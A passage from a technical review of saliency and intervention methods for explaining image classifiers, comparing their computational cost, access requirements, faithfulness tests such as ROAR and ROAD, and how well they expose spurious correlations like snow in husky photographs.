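The path-intervention search of Ahmad and colleagues tests every node on every example photograph of a class, so it takes one pass per node for each photograph. Once the graph is complete, explaining another photograph of that class takes a single forward pass.

For example, a search that covers all 3,904 channels in ResNet18's main convolutional layers and uses 50 photographs needs 195,200 passes for one class. RISE with 8,000 masks uses as many passes on about 24 photographs, so path interventions take less computation in total from the 25th photograph of the class onwards. Score-CAM needs only 512 passes per photograph, one for each channel in ResNet18's last convolutional layer, so path interventions take less computation than Score-CAM only after 381 photographs. They take more than Grad-CAM in any realistic use.

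At 1.1 milliseconds per pass, the search would take about three and a half minutes for one class and two and a half days for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. These are probably overestimates, since ResNet18 is smaller than the network that Novello and colleagues timed. Each class needs its own search, because the graph for "husky" does not explain how the network classifies a goldfish. For ten photographs from each of the 1,000 classes, RISE would need 80 million passes and path interventions would need 195 million. Retraining the network also means repeating the search.

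Two changes make the search much cheaper:

- **Shortened passes.** Cutting a path leaves all the earlier layers unchanged, so the software can store their output and run only the rest. Most of ResNet18's channels are in its later layers. By a count of the multiplications, this reduces the cost to about 27 percent, or 53,000 full passes, and RISE then matches it after about seven photographs.
- **Fewer layers.** The heatmap uses only the critical nodes in the last convolutional layer and their critical parents in the layer below. Testing those 1,024 channels on 50 photographs takes 51,200 very short passes, with about as much arithmetic as 1,700 full ones. That is less than RISE needs for one photograph, but the search then reveals nothing about the earlier layers.

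Ahmad and colleagues save a great deal of computation by cutting a node's selected connections together. ResNet18's main convolutional layers have about 1.2 million connections between channels, and testing each one separately on 50 photographs would take 61 million passes per class. Ahmad and colleagues describe the amount of computation their method needs as reasonable, and these estimates support that description for a few classes.

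### Grouping the channels

Score-CAM needs a lot of computation because it treats each feature map as a separate mask, even though many maps are similar. Group-CAM splits the maps into a few groups and makes one mask per group. The explanations seem to lose little quality. In tests by Xuan and colleagues, Group-CAM had a better combined insertion and deletion score than Score-CAM in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. On ImageNet, it did slightly worse with VGG16 (0.508 against 0.531) and much better with ResNet50 (0.511 against 0.390).

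Cluster-CAM groups similar maps with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and averages each cluster. It then masks the photograph with each average, and its heatmap is a weighted difference between the cluster with the highest class score and the one with the lowest. With six clusters it took 0.382 seconds. It used 43 times fewer passes than Score-CAM but was only 12 times faster, probably because clustering takes most of the remaining time. The user has to choose the number of clusters, which changes the heatmap. For a picture of a glass of beer, two clusters worked best on the network AlexNet, while other pictures needed more. Trying several values for each photograph would reduce the time saved.

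When gradients are available, they can approximate the ablations directly. XGrad-CAM, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, gives feature map $k$ the weight

$$\alpha_{ck} = \sum_r \frac{a_k(r)}{\sum_{r'} a_k(r')}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_k(r)}$$

XGrad-CAM weights each feature map by an average of its gradient that counts the gradient most where the map is active, while Grad-CAM uses a plain average. Multiplying the XGrad-CAM weight by the map's total activation estimates how far the score would fall if the map were zero. For VGG16's last convolutional layer, the errors in these estimates added up to 8.5 percent of the measured effects, compared with 31.3 percent for Grad-CAM. Both methods took 0.021 seconds.

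This result weakens one argument for spending extra computation on gradient-free methods. If flat stretches badly distorted the gradients in that layer, the estimates could not come so close on average. They could still be far off for individual maps, and they don't cover the effect of removing several maps at once.

### Getting more from each mask

RISE averages the scores of random masks, and that average settles slowly. Novello and colleagues use the masks differently. They divide the photograph into 49 patches, show each one with probability 1/2, and measure how strongly the class score depends on whether a patch is visible. Their measure is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. For masks of this kind, its definition simplifies to a comparison between pairs of masks:

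$$\mathrm{HSIC}_i = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big(E\big[\ell \mid \text{both masks treat patch } i \text{ alike}\big] - E\big[\ell \mid \text{they treat it differently}\big]\Big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the similarity of the two class scores, which is 1 when the scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. Suppose the score is 1 when the husky's face is visible and 0 otherwise, and the similarity between scores of 1 and 0 is 0.2. The face then gets a value of (1 − 0.2)/4 = 0.2. A patch of background gets 0, whereas RISE would give it a positive value.

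An older approach uses Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variance in the score each patch accounts for. According to Novello and colleagues, Sobol indices need $p(d+2)$ passes for $d$ patches to reach an error of the order that HSIC reaches with $p$. With 49 patches, that is 51 times as many. The measured difference was smaller, as their results for ResNet50 show:

| Method | Seconds per explanation | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
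|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 8.427 | 0.114 | 0.554 |
| LIME | 6.480 | 0.186 | 0.472 |
| Sobol | 5.254 | 0.121 | 0.370 |
| HSIC, 1,536 passes | 1.668 | 0.105 | 0.481 |
| HSIC, 764 passes | 0.956 | 0.106 | 0.470 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.127 | 0.124 | 0.497 |

HSIC with 764 passes was almost nine times faster than RISE and did better on deletion, but clearly worse on insertion. Doubling its passes barely changed either score, so the gap on insertion is probably not due to sampling noise. Novello and colleagues suggest that RISE does better on insertion because its heatmaps are more spread out.

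The same passes also show which pairs of patches matter together. For a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, above the 8.2 of the most important single patch. But HSIC has no sign, so a patch that lowers the class score gets the same value as one that raises it by the same amount.

### Training a network to explain

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, move almost the whole cost to the start, as path interventions do. They train a second network to predict which regions matter to the first:

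1. Hide each of $p$ regions in turn in each of $N$ training photographs, and record how much the classifier's error rises. This takes $N(p+1)$ passes.
2. Rescale the increases for each photograph so that they add up to 1.
3. Train the second network to predict these values from the photograph alone.

Schwab and Karlen's ImageNet example was a classifier that distinguishes gorillas from zebras, with each photograph divided into 196 regions. If each class has about 1,300 photographs and 60 percent were used for training, the first step took roughly 307,000 passes. LIME, which they ran with 10,000 samples per photograph, would need about that many passes to explain 31 photographs. Training the explainer then took 372 seconds on a Titan Xp GPU. After that, each explanation took about as long as a gradient-based one. On 100 test photographs, the explanations identified important pixels significantly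 better than LIME's.

However, measuring the effects directly takes only 197 passes per photograph, so the trained explainer saves passes only once it has explained more photographs than it was trained on, about 1,560 in this example. Its output for each new photograph is also an untested prediction of what masking would do. Schwab and Karlen address this by training several explainers on resampled data and using their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, which multiplies the computation needed for training. Because the first step hides one region at a time, the explainer also learns to ignore ears and muzzles when the network can use either one.

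### Access

Many users can't open up the network at all. Novello and colleagues consider the most common case to be a model that a third party provides through an online interface or on specialised hardware. The methods differ widely in what they require:

| Method | Access to the network | Other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | predicted labels | none |
| RISE, LIME, HSIC | class probabilities | none |
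| CXPlain | class probabilities | a labelled training set |
| Score-CAM | class scores, and one reading of the feature maps | none |
| Grad-CAM | feature maps and gradients | none |
| Ablation-CAM | feature maps that the user can overwrite | none |
| SUNY-filter | weights that the user can change | none |
| Path interventions | weights that the user can change | examples of the class |

ReX needs the least access to the network, because its search only checks whether the predicted label stays the same. Score-CAM is nearly a black-box method, because after reading the feature maps once, it needs only the network's scores for masked photographs.

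Black-box access can still be slow or expensive, since each pass is a request to a remote server. If an interface accepts ten requests per second, RISE's 8,000 masks take over 13 minutes per photograph, and HSIC's 764 take 76 seconds. The provider may also charge for each request. Extra passes on a user's own machine require little beyond time and electricity, so methods that need fewer passes matter most where access is most restricted.

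Working with a network's internals also takes programming. Someone has to choose a layer and write code that fits the architecture, and a path intervention has to account for shortcuts and batch normalisation. RISE runs unchanged on any classifier, so *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing* uses it as a control when comparing explanations across architectures.

Path interventions need example images, and this can be the hardest requirement to meet. ImageNet has over a thousand images for most classes, but a hospital may have only five scans of a rare disease. With so few, a significance test can reliably detect only the largest and most consistent effects. RISE and Ablation-CAM need only one scan to explain the network's output for it.

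## Faithfulness and how it is tested

We don't know in advance which regions or filters a trained network relies on, so there is nothing to check an explanation against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who did know would not need the explanation. Most tests of faithfulness are therefore indirect. They remove whatever the explanation marks as important and measure how much the output changes. But the removal itself can change the output, whether or not the network relied on what was removed. This problem affects both the tests and the explanations that work by removal.

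### Black patches and crossword puzzles

When part of a photograph is hidden, a network's score may fall because evidence is missing or because the mask resembles something else, like the oval patch on grey that a network can classify as a balloon. To measure how common this second problem is, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. When they removed a random half of each image, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The label often changed even when they removed the least important patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new labels were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones.

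Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours for the removed patches, and the top patches for any two colours agreed little more than random selections would. They then blacked out the top patches according to four rankings: LIME's own, LIME's for a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, LIME's for a transformer, and a random one. All four changed the original network's predicted label about equally often. The black patches had distorted both LIME and the test of LIME, so the experiment can't show how much of the failure came from LIME and how much from the test.

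A transformer can leave out some patches of the image, whereas a convolutional layer needs a complete grid. When Jain and colleagues dropped patches from a transformer, its own LIME explanation clearly beat the other three, but this advantage comes from dropping the patches. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) instead blacked out patches for a transformer that reads brain scans. Hiding irrelevant areas changed its answer from "tumor" to "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible.

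They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class $c$ on whole images, $p_c$, and on masked ones, $q_c$:

$$B = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a network classifies half of the unmasked scans and 90 percent of the masked ones as "healthy", $B$ is 0.37. The measure can miss serious errors because it uses only the total for each label. If "tumor" and "healthy" were equally common and masking swapped the label of every scan, $B$ would be zero.

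Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias without changing the network. They apply a linear correction to its activation scores, fitted so that a masked image gets the same label the network gives the whole image. With this correction, LIME ranked the regions of the brain scans more accurately. But some of the random masks used for fitting cover the tumour, and the target label for those images is still "tumor". This partly trains the correction to ignore the loss of real evidence, and only its simplicity limits how far it can do so. The correction also needs a weight for every pair of classes, about a million for ImageNet, which makes overfitting a risk.

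### ROAR

Hooker and colleagues wanted to separate lost evidence from unfamiliar images. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has three steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test photograph.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of pixels in each photograph with the average colour.
3. Train new networks of the same design on the altered training photographs and measure their accuracy on the altered test photographs.

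Because the new networks were trained on masked images, a fall in accuracy should mean that the masking removed useful information. Lower accuracy therefore indicates a better map.

Hooker and colleagues showed the effect of retraining with a linear model fitted to artificial data, in which only four of 16 features carried information about the label. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but when they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone.

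The gap is just as large on photographs. Replacing a random 90 percent of pixels reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.7 percent to 0.5 percent without retraining, but only to 63.5 percent with retraining. So about 63 of the 76 points were lost because the network had not been trained on such images, and only 13 because information was missing. The deletion metric involves no retraining, so its curves combine the two effects.

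In ROAR tests, gradient-based maps made with plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and usually did worse. Two variants that combine the maps from 15 noisy copies of each photograph did far better. The experiments involved training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 networks in all.

None of the 18 methods tested was gradient-free, and computing time is an obvious obstacle to testing such methods. Novello and colleagues measured 8.4 seconds per explanation for RISE. At that rate, computing maps for ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs would take about 125 days on one graphics card, before any retraining.

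More fundamentally, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020) note in *GANMEX* that ROAR evaluates a series of new networks, so its results reflect the key features of the dataset more than the network being explained. Suppose a network recognises huskies only by the snow, and a faithful map highlights the snow. When ROAR covers the snow, the new network learns to recognise the dogs, and accuracy stays high. Accuracy also stays high if an unfaithful map highlights the dogs, because the new network learns to use the snow. ROAR gives both maps a poor score, so its scores don't distinguish the faithful map from the unfaithful one.

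### ROAD and the shape of the mask

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the masks. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task where the label is whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR masks it, and the new network can infer the label from the mask's position. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the map a poor score even though the map identified the right pixels.

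Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, without pixel values, to find out how much information the masks carry. The network reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for one trained on the full images.

An alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the hidden pixels hard to spot by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each diagonal one has a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours have a value of 100 and the diagonal ones 40, the pixel gets 80 before noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also hidden, the method solves the equations for all of them together.

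Rong and colleagues ranked eight gradient-based methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. A good map should do well on both tests. With a fixed fill colour and retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. With the new fill it was 0.61. The new fill also made retraining largely unnecessary, because the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. It also means that a method like RISE needs maps only for the test photographs, which makes ROAD practical for it.

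However, ROAR and ROAD both reward blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) applied a Gaussian blur to saliency maps before scoring them. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

The reason seems to be the shape of the removed area. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a network can compensate for many scattered gaps but not for one large one. On photographs of birds, a retrained network reached 71 percent accuracy when a random half of the pixels was replaced, but only 28 percent when one random rectangle of the same total area was covered. ROAR would rate the rectangle as a much better explanation because accuracy fell further, even though the rectangle was placed without any reference to the network.

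Blurring Grad-CAM's maps, which are already coarse, gave no clear result. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), a method that scored slightly below Grad-CAM on ROAR matched it after smoothing. The maps from RISE, the other CAM methods and path interventions are also coarse, so they would probably have an advantage over pixel-level gradient maps on ROAR and ROAD even if they are no more faithful. This bias should affect comparisons among the coarse methods less.

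### Switching off hidden regions inside the network

In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) limit the influence of hidden regions layer by layer instead of painting over them. They tested this layer masking with LIME on 512 images by removing the 20 regions that LIME ranked highest. With one way of dividing up the image, accuracy fell to 0.23 with layer masking, 0.35 with grey fill and 0.57 with black fill (lower is better).

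Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, go further. Their method for convolutional networks, ConvAD, runs the photograph through the network together with a mask that records which pixels count as hidden:

1. After a convolution, work out what share of the cells beneath the filter was visible at each position.
2. If the share is no higher than a threshold, set that position to zero in every feature map.
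3. Carry the updated mask forward and repeat, with extra checks wherever the feature maps change size.

They prove that when nothing is hidden, the modified network gives the same output as the original. Layer masking doesn't guarantee this.

Chanchal and colleagues tested ConvAD on three convolutional networks and 150 photographs from each of three datasets. They used ReX, LIME and Grad-CAM to extract small sets of pixels sufficient for the network to give the label, then pasted each set onto 100 plain backgrounds and 100 photographs of other classes. The robustness of a set is the share of backgrounds on which the network still gives the label.

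In the reported tests, ConvAD's sets were 30 to 40 percent more robust on average than the alternatives. On plain backgrounds, ConvAD was the best or close to the best for every network and dataset, while no single fill colour was consistently good. All methods did worse on photographs of other classes, where ConvAD's robustness was only about 20 percent for sets that had to reach 90 percent of the original confidence, because a real photograph contains evidence for another label.

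Masking and ConvAD can give very different explanations. Chanchal and colleagues tried four fill values when masking a photograph of an ibex. Each produced a set of pixels that the network labelled "ibex" but that included no part of the animal, while ConvAD's set included part of it. In general, sets from different fill values overlapped with one another much more than with ConvAD's.

The robustness test is useful evidence, especially since it pastes pixels onto backgrounds, which is closer to ordinary masking than to ConvAD. But it shows only that a set of pixels can produce the label on other backgrounds, not that the network relied on those pixels in the original photograph. The ibex example has the same limit, because a network may well recognise an ibex by the rocks.

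ConvAD lets some hidden information through at the edge of a hidden region, where a filter covers hidden and visible pixels together. Scattered masks, like those of a pixel-level method, have many such edges, so they leak more. ConvAD also needs access to the network's internals, so using it with ReX or LIME gives up their main practical advantage, which is that they work without that access.

ConvAD removes the false edges and colours from the input, but it only partly solves the off-distribution problem because it produces unusual activations inside the network. Many convolutional networks pad the image with zeros, so their filters have processed zeros at the border during training, but not a large block of them in the middle of a picture.

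### A network with a filter missing

Interventions on weights face the same objection. VGG16 was not trained with any of its filters set to zero, so zeroing one gives the later layers a combination of feature maps that did not occur in training. Grant, Han and colleagues found that common interventions often have this effect. The size of the intervention also matters. Zeroing one of 512 filters is a small disturbance, but SUNY-filter's sufficiency test keeps one filter and zeroes the other 511, which is more like hiding nearly the whole photograph.

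Retraining would be even less helpful for testing filters than it is for images. A new VGG16 with 511 filters in its last convolutional layer would probably be about as accurate as one with 512, because training would divide the computation differently among the filters. Judged by accuracy after retraining, almost no single filter would matter, even though the original network might depend heavily on some of them.

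It is better to choose the replacement value carefully. Cirillo and colleagues list three replacements, each with a close counterpart in image masking. Using zero is like filling with black, using the average over a dataset is like filling with grey, and using the value from another photograph (resampled ablation) is like pasting in a patch from another picture.

They can give different answers for the same filter. Suppose a filter's activation $a$ is 0 on half of all photographs and 4 on the other half, and the next layer computes $\max(0, a-1)$. On a photograph of a husky, $a$ is 4 and the next layer outputs 3.

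| Replacement | Value of $a$ | Result in the next layer | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Resampled | 0 or 4, equally often | 0 or 3 | 1.5 on average |

Zero ablation measures what the network loses when the filter outputs zero. Mean ablation measures the effect of the filter's deviation from its mean output, but here that mean never occurs on any photograph. Resampled ablation uses only values that do occur, and it measures the effect of losing the filter's information about this particular photograph.

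Zero ablation differs most from mean and resampled ablation for filters that are always active. If a filter has the value 5 on every photograph, it carries no information about the image and acts as a constant that later layers have adapted to. Zeroing it could still ruin the network's accuracy, which would put it at the top of a ranking, but mean and resampled ablation would leave the output unchanged. Zeroing is therefore the right test of whether the filter can be deleted, while the other two are better suited to explaining why the network chose "husky" over "goldfish".

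Resampling also has drawbacks. Each value is normal for its filter, but the combination may not be, since one feature map comes from a goldfish and the rest from a husky. The donor photograph can also add evidence for its own class, so the effect of a single swap mixes the loss of husky evidence with the addition of goldfish evidence. Averaging over many donors reduces this problem but takes one run of the network per donor. Żukowska and colleagues limit it by using a copy of the same photograph, with the object painted out, as the donor.

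Ablation-CAM, CausAdv, SUNY-filter and, by default, path interventions all set part of the network to zero. Their rankings may therefore include filters that matter only for the constant value they contribute. Repeating a ranking with all three replacements would show how many of these filters it includes.

### Tests that resemble the methods they score

The deletion and insertion tests hide pixels, as RISE, LIME and occlusion do, so they favour methods that choose pixels by masking them. The neuron-masking test of Ahmad and colleagues similarly favours their own method, which cuts a neuron's outgoing weights, because this is similar to masking the neuron.

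A method can score badly even on a test that uses the same kind of intervention as the method. RISE hides random regions, while the deletion test removes pixels in order of importance, and a ranking based on removing filters one at a time can fail when many are removed together, because of redundancy. These tests are also useful to some users, who want to know what happens if they hide a region or delete a filter. But a good score is weak evidence of how the method compares with one that intervenes somewhere else.

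Gradient-free explanations and causal interventions on weights often can't be compared on the same test. RISE and ReX don't rank neurons, so a neuron-masking test can't evaluate them. Deletion and insertion tests can evaluate path interventions only after the results are converted to a heatmap. The closest to a fair comparison is between SUNY's two variants, where the one that masks regions did better on the scores that mask the image. Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and CausAdv all assign one number to each filter, so a neuron-masking test could include them alongside SUNY-filter and path interventions.

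Training can make the resemblance even closer. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) train a network that produces masks together with the classifier it explains. The classifier learns from both whole images and masked ones, in which noise matched to each photograph replaces the hidden parts. This should make masked images much more familiar to the classifier. But the training also pushes the classifier to represent masked and whole images similarly, so a good insertion score is close to what the system was trained to achieve. The method also explains a classifier trained alongside the mask network, so it can't reveal what an existing network depends on.

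Even two image-masking scores can favour different methods. In the ImageNet comparison by Bodria and colleagues, RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50. The best deletion score, 0.014, went to ε-LRP and DeepLIFT, which both pass the class score backwards through the network to individual pixels. (DeepLIFT is the method of Shrikumar and colleagues.)

The shape of the maps is a likely reason, as in Novello and colleagues' comparison. Inserting pixels in the order of a diffuse map soon reveals a connected piece of the dog, whereas the top pixels of a sharp map are scattered dots that don't form a recognisable object. Scattered dots are an advantage for deletion, because they can disrupt the patterns that the early filters detect all over the image. A deletion score of 0.014 would result if the probability fell in a straight line from 0.9 to zero as the first 3 percent of the pixels were removed.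 If those pixels are scattered, a person would still see the dog clearly, so the fall is probably due more to the black dots than to missing evidence.

The choice of fill widens the gap. Petsiuk and colleagues use a blurred canvas for insertion, partly because it gives every method a higher score. They don't blur for deletion, because a good classifier can infer a small blurred region from its surroundings and the aim is to "fool the classifier as quickly as possible". Deletion thus uses the fill that is more likely to mislead the network. Subtracting one score from the other, as Xuan and colleagues do for SUNY, gives a single number but doesn't remove either bias.

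### Random weights and known causes

Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised sanity checks that don't depend on masking. The checks randomise a network's weights or its training labels and measure how much the explanation changes. If the heatmap for "husky" looks the same after the weights are replaced with random numbers, it can't be showing what the network learned about huskies. An edge detector would fail this check because it never uses the network.

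The methods should respond to the check differently. RISE depends only on the class probabilities, so its map should change as soon as those become random. Score-CAM's heatmap might not change much if only the layers after the last convolution are randomised. Its feature maps would stay the same, and its softmax weights are always positive, so if most of the maps are brightest on the dog, the heatmap will be too. The softmax weights would change, however, so a list of the top filters could pass the check even if the heatmap fails it. For path interventions, the check amounts to comparing the graphs of trained and random networks, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends.

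Passing a weight-randomization test is weak evidence that a heatmap is faithful, because a heatmap that explains nothing can also pass. For example, a random pattern seeded with the network's weights would change completely with every new set of weights.

The most direct test is a network or dataset built so that the right answer is known. Hooker and colleagues' data with four useful features is a simple example. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network, which is blind to a strip at the bottom of the image, and Domeniconi and colleagues' images with pasted shapes are more realistic. None of these tests covers both kinds of method, because they score only features or image regions, not rankings of filters or graphs of paths.

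The blind network would also be a useful test for black-box methods, because hiding pixels in the bottom strip of its input can never change the output. An exact ReX explanation contains no unnecessary pixels, so it would leave the strip out. An exact RISE map would give the whole strip the same neutral value if its masks hide each pixel independently.

The same construction could test filters. In a network that ends with average pooling and one linear layer, setting the weight from a chosen filter to "husky" to zero guarantees that the filter has no effect on the husky activation score. If the network also had a blind strip, it would contain one region and one filter known to have no effect on that score. RISE and ReX could be compared on regions, and Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM, SUNY and path interventions on both regions and filters. Score-CAM would probably give the disconnected filter a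 substantial weight, as it does with the unconnected fur filter.

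## Spurious correlations

A husky classifier that relies on snow has learned a shortcut, because snow often appears with huskies in the training photographs but is not part of what makes a dog a husky. If the classifier ignores the snow but a heatmap highlights it, the heatmap gives a false attribution. Researchers often call both problems "spurious correlations", although the remedy is a better network in the first case and a better explanation in the second.

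### A husky in the snow

| | Heatmap highlights the snow | Heatmap highlights only the dog |
|---|---|---|
| **Network relies on the snow** | faithful, and reveals the shortcut | false attribution that hides the shortcut |
| **Network ignores the snow** | false attribution that raises a false alarm | faithful, with no shortcut to reveal |

If the network relies on the snow, a faithful explanation has to show the snow, even though the heatmap will look wrong to anyone who knows dogs. A heatmap of the same network that highlights only the dog looks right, and the pointing game would count it as a hit, but it leads people to trust a classifier that may fail on a husky photographed on grass. This does more harm than a false alarm, which mostly wastes effort, for example if someone collects new photographs to fix a network that had no fault.

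Ahmad and colleagues object that saliency methods are susceptible to spurious correlations, which they trace either to the network's training or to the method itself, but they treat these two problems as one. If the correlation comes from training, a method that filters it out hides a fault in the network. For the white wolf that ResNet18 labelled "malamute", they describe the other methods' heatmaps as failing or noisy. Nobody knows what the network relied on in that photograph, so the tidiness of a heatmap is not evidence that it is faithful. They did not test their method on a network with a planted shortcut.

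### The charge that heatmaps show only correlations

Narendra and colleagues made this criticism of CAM and Grad-CAM. Ahmad and colleagues extend it to methods that perturb the image, including RISE and LIME. They say these methods measure correlations between changes to the input and the network's output.

However, RISE makes those changes itself. It draws its masks at random, so whether a mask shows the snow can't depend on the breed, the weather or anything else in the photograph. Randomised trials use the same principle. If $m$ is 1 when a region is visible and 0 when it is hidden, then

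$$E[f \mid m=1] - E[f \mid m=0] = E[f \mid do(m=1)] - E[f \mid do(m=0)]$$

The left side is a difference between observed averages, and the right side is an average causal effect. If the "husky" score averages 0.8 with the snow visible and 0.3 with it hidden, showing the snow raises the score by 0.5 on average. RISE reports only the 0.8, but when each region is visible in half of the masks, the effect is twice the difference between the heatmap value and the average score over all masks, here 2 × (0.8 − 0.55) = 0.5. ReX doesn't choose all its masks at random, but each of its tests changes only the mask, so any change in the label must come from the mask.

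The abstract of Penzel and Denzler's 2026 conference paper, *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, repeats the criticism that existing explanations of single decisions focus on associations. But the paper later uses Pearl's causal hierarchy, which separates questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals, and correctly places RISE and the sliding square on the level of intervention.

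The causal effect that RISE measures is still narrow. It applies to masked photographs, which are often off-distribution, and greying out snow is not the same as photographing the dog on grass. RISE also doesn't show which filters carry the effect. And because its masks hide neighbouring pixels together, a snow pixel beside the husky's ear is usually visible when the ear is, so it gets credit for the ear even if the network ignores snow. The charge of spurious correlation is therefore correct for single pixels.

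The table applies the same reasoning to the other methods.

| Method | Causal effect it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CAM, Grad-CAM | a small change to a feature map | hiding a region of the photograph |
| RISE, LIME, ReX | hiding regions behind a particular fill | the same change in a natural photograph, and the mechanism |
| Score-CAM | showing only the region where a filter responds | the filter's own contribution |
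| Ablation-CAM | zeroing a feature map | whether each highlighted region contributes |
| Path interventions | cutting a node's selected weights | whether each highlighted region contributes |

"Correlation" is the wrong word even for Grad-CAM, since a gradient is the effect of a tiny intervention, calculated without carrying it out. But the practical complaint of Narendra and colleagues does apply to Grad-CAM, because its heatmap doesn't predict what masking a region would do. The criticism about correlation also partly applies to their own model, since some of the runs they fitted it to involved no intervention.

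### Why the weights can't identify a shortcut

Suppose a filter responds to bright, smooth areas such as snow, and cutting its connections lowers the "husky" score by 3 points. This shows that the network relies on the filter, but not that the reliance is a mistake. If the same output were used to mean "photographed in winter", the weights and measured effects would be the same, but snow would be legitimate evidence. No experiment on the network alone, whether it cuts connections or masks the image, can distinguish the two cases, because the difference is in how snow relates to the label in the world.

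Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, say that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise. A dataset of ovarian follicles used by Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, illustrates why. Growing follicles are usually larger than primordial ones, but the correct way to tell them apart is by their layers of cells, so size is a shortcut. A programmer who didn't know this might well accept size as a sensible cue.

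Experts can also disagree about which features are spurious. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the shape of a traffic sign as spurious and its content as causal. Yet many countries reserve the octagon for stop signs so that drivers can recognise them by shape.

The labels that path interventions assign also don't show whether a filter reflects a spurious correlation. On photographs of huskies in snow, a filter that detects snow raises the "husky" score, so it counts as critical, and a repair that masks the harmful neurons leaves it in place. On photographs of huskies on grass, the same filter is inactive and counts as neutral. Comparing the two graphs would identify the filter, but only someone who already suspected that the network relied on snow would think to collect both sets of photographs.

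### LIME's husky study

The best-known evidence that explanations expose shortcuts comes from Ribeiro and colleagues. They deliberately built a bad classifier by training a simple model on features that Google's Inception network extracted from 20 photographs of wolves and huskies. Every wolf in the training set had snow behind it, and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

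Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning looked at ten of the husky-wolf classifier's predictions and answered questions about it. Eight predictions were right. The two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
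| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the conditions were favourable. Snow is easy to see and name, the two mistakes were strong hints, and nearly half the students had suspected the background before seeing any explanation. No control group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so part of the change may come from repetition. The study also included no classifier without a spurious correlation, so it could not measure false alarms.

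### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues tested a harder case, in which users don't know what the shortcut might be. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. For some networks, they altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag or a pair of stripes, or by blurring the background.

To verify that a network relied on the planted cue, they added the cue to images from other classes and counted how often the label switched to the cue's class. They required the label to switch on more than 85 percent of images for a network that relied on the cue, and on less than 10 percent for a normal one. This check is itself an intervention on the input, and it directly tests whether a network relies on a cue, provided the tester knows which cue to add.

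They then compared heatmaps of tagged images with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. The table gives the visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. "Uses" and "ignores" refer to whether the network relies on the tag.

| Method | Hands, uses | Hands, ignores | Knees, uses | Knees, ignores | Dogs, uses | Dogs, ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
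| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but often almost as strongly when the network did not use it. With plain gradients on images of dogs, the heatmap from the network that did not use the tag was even closer to the ideal one. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

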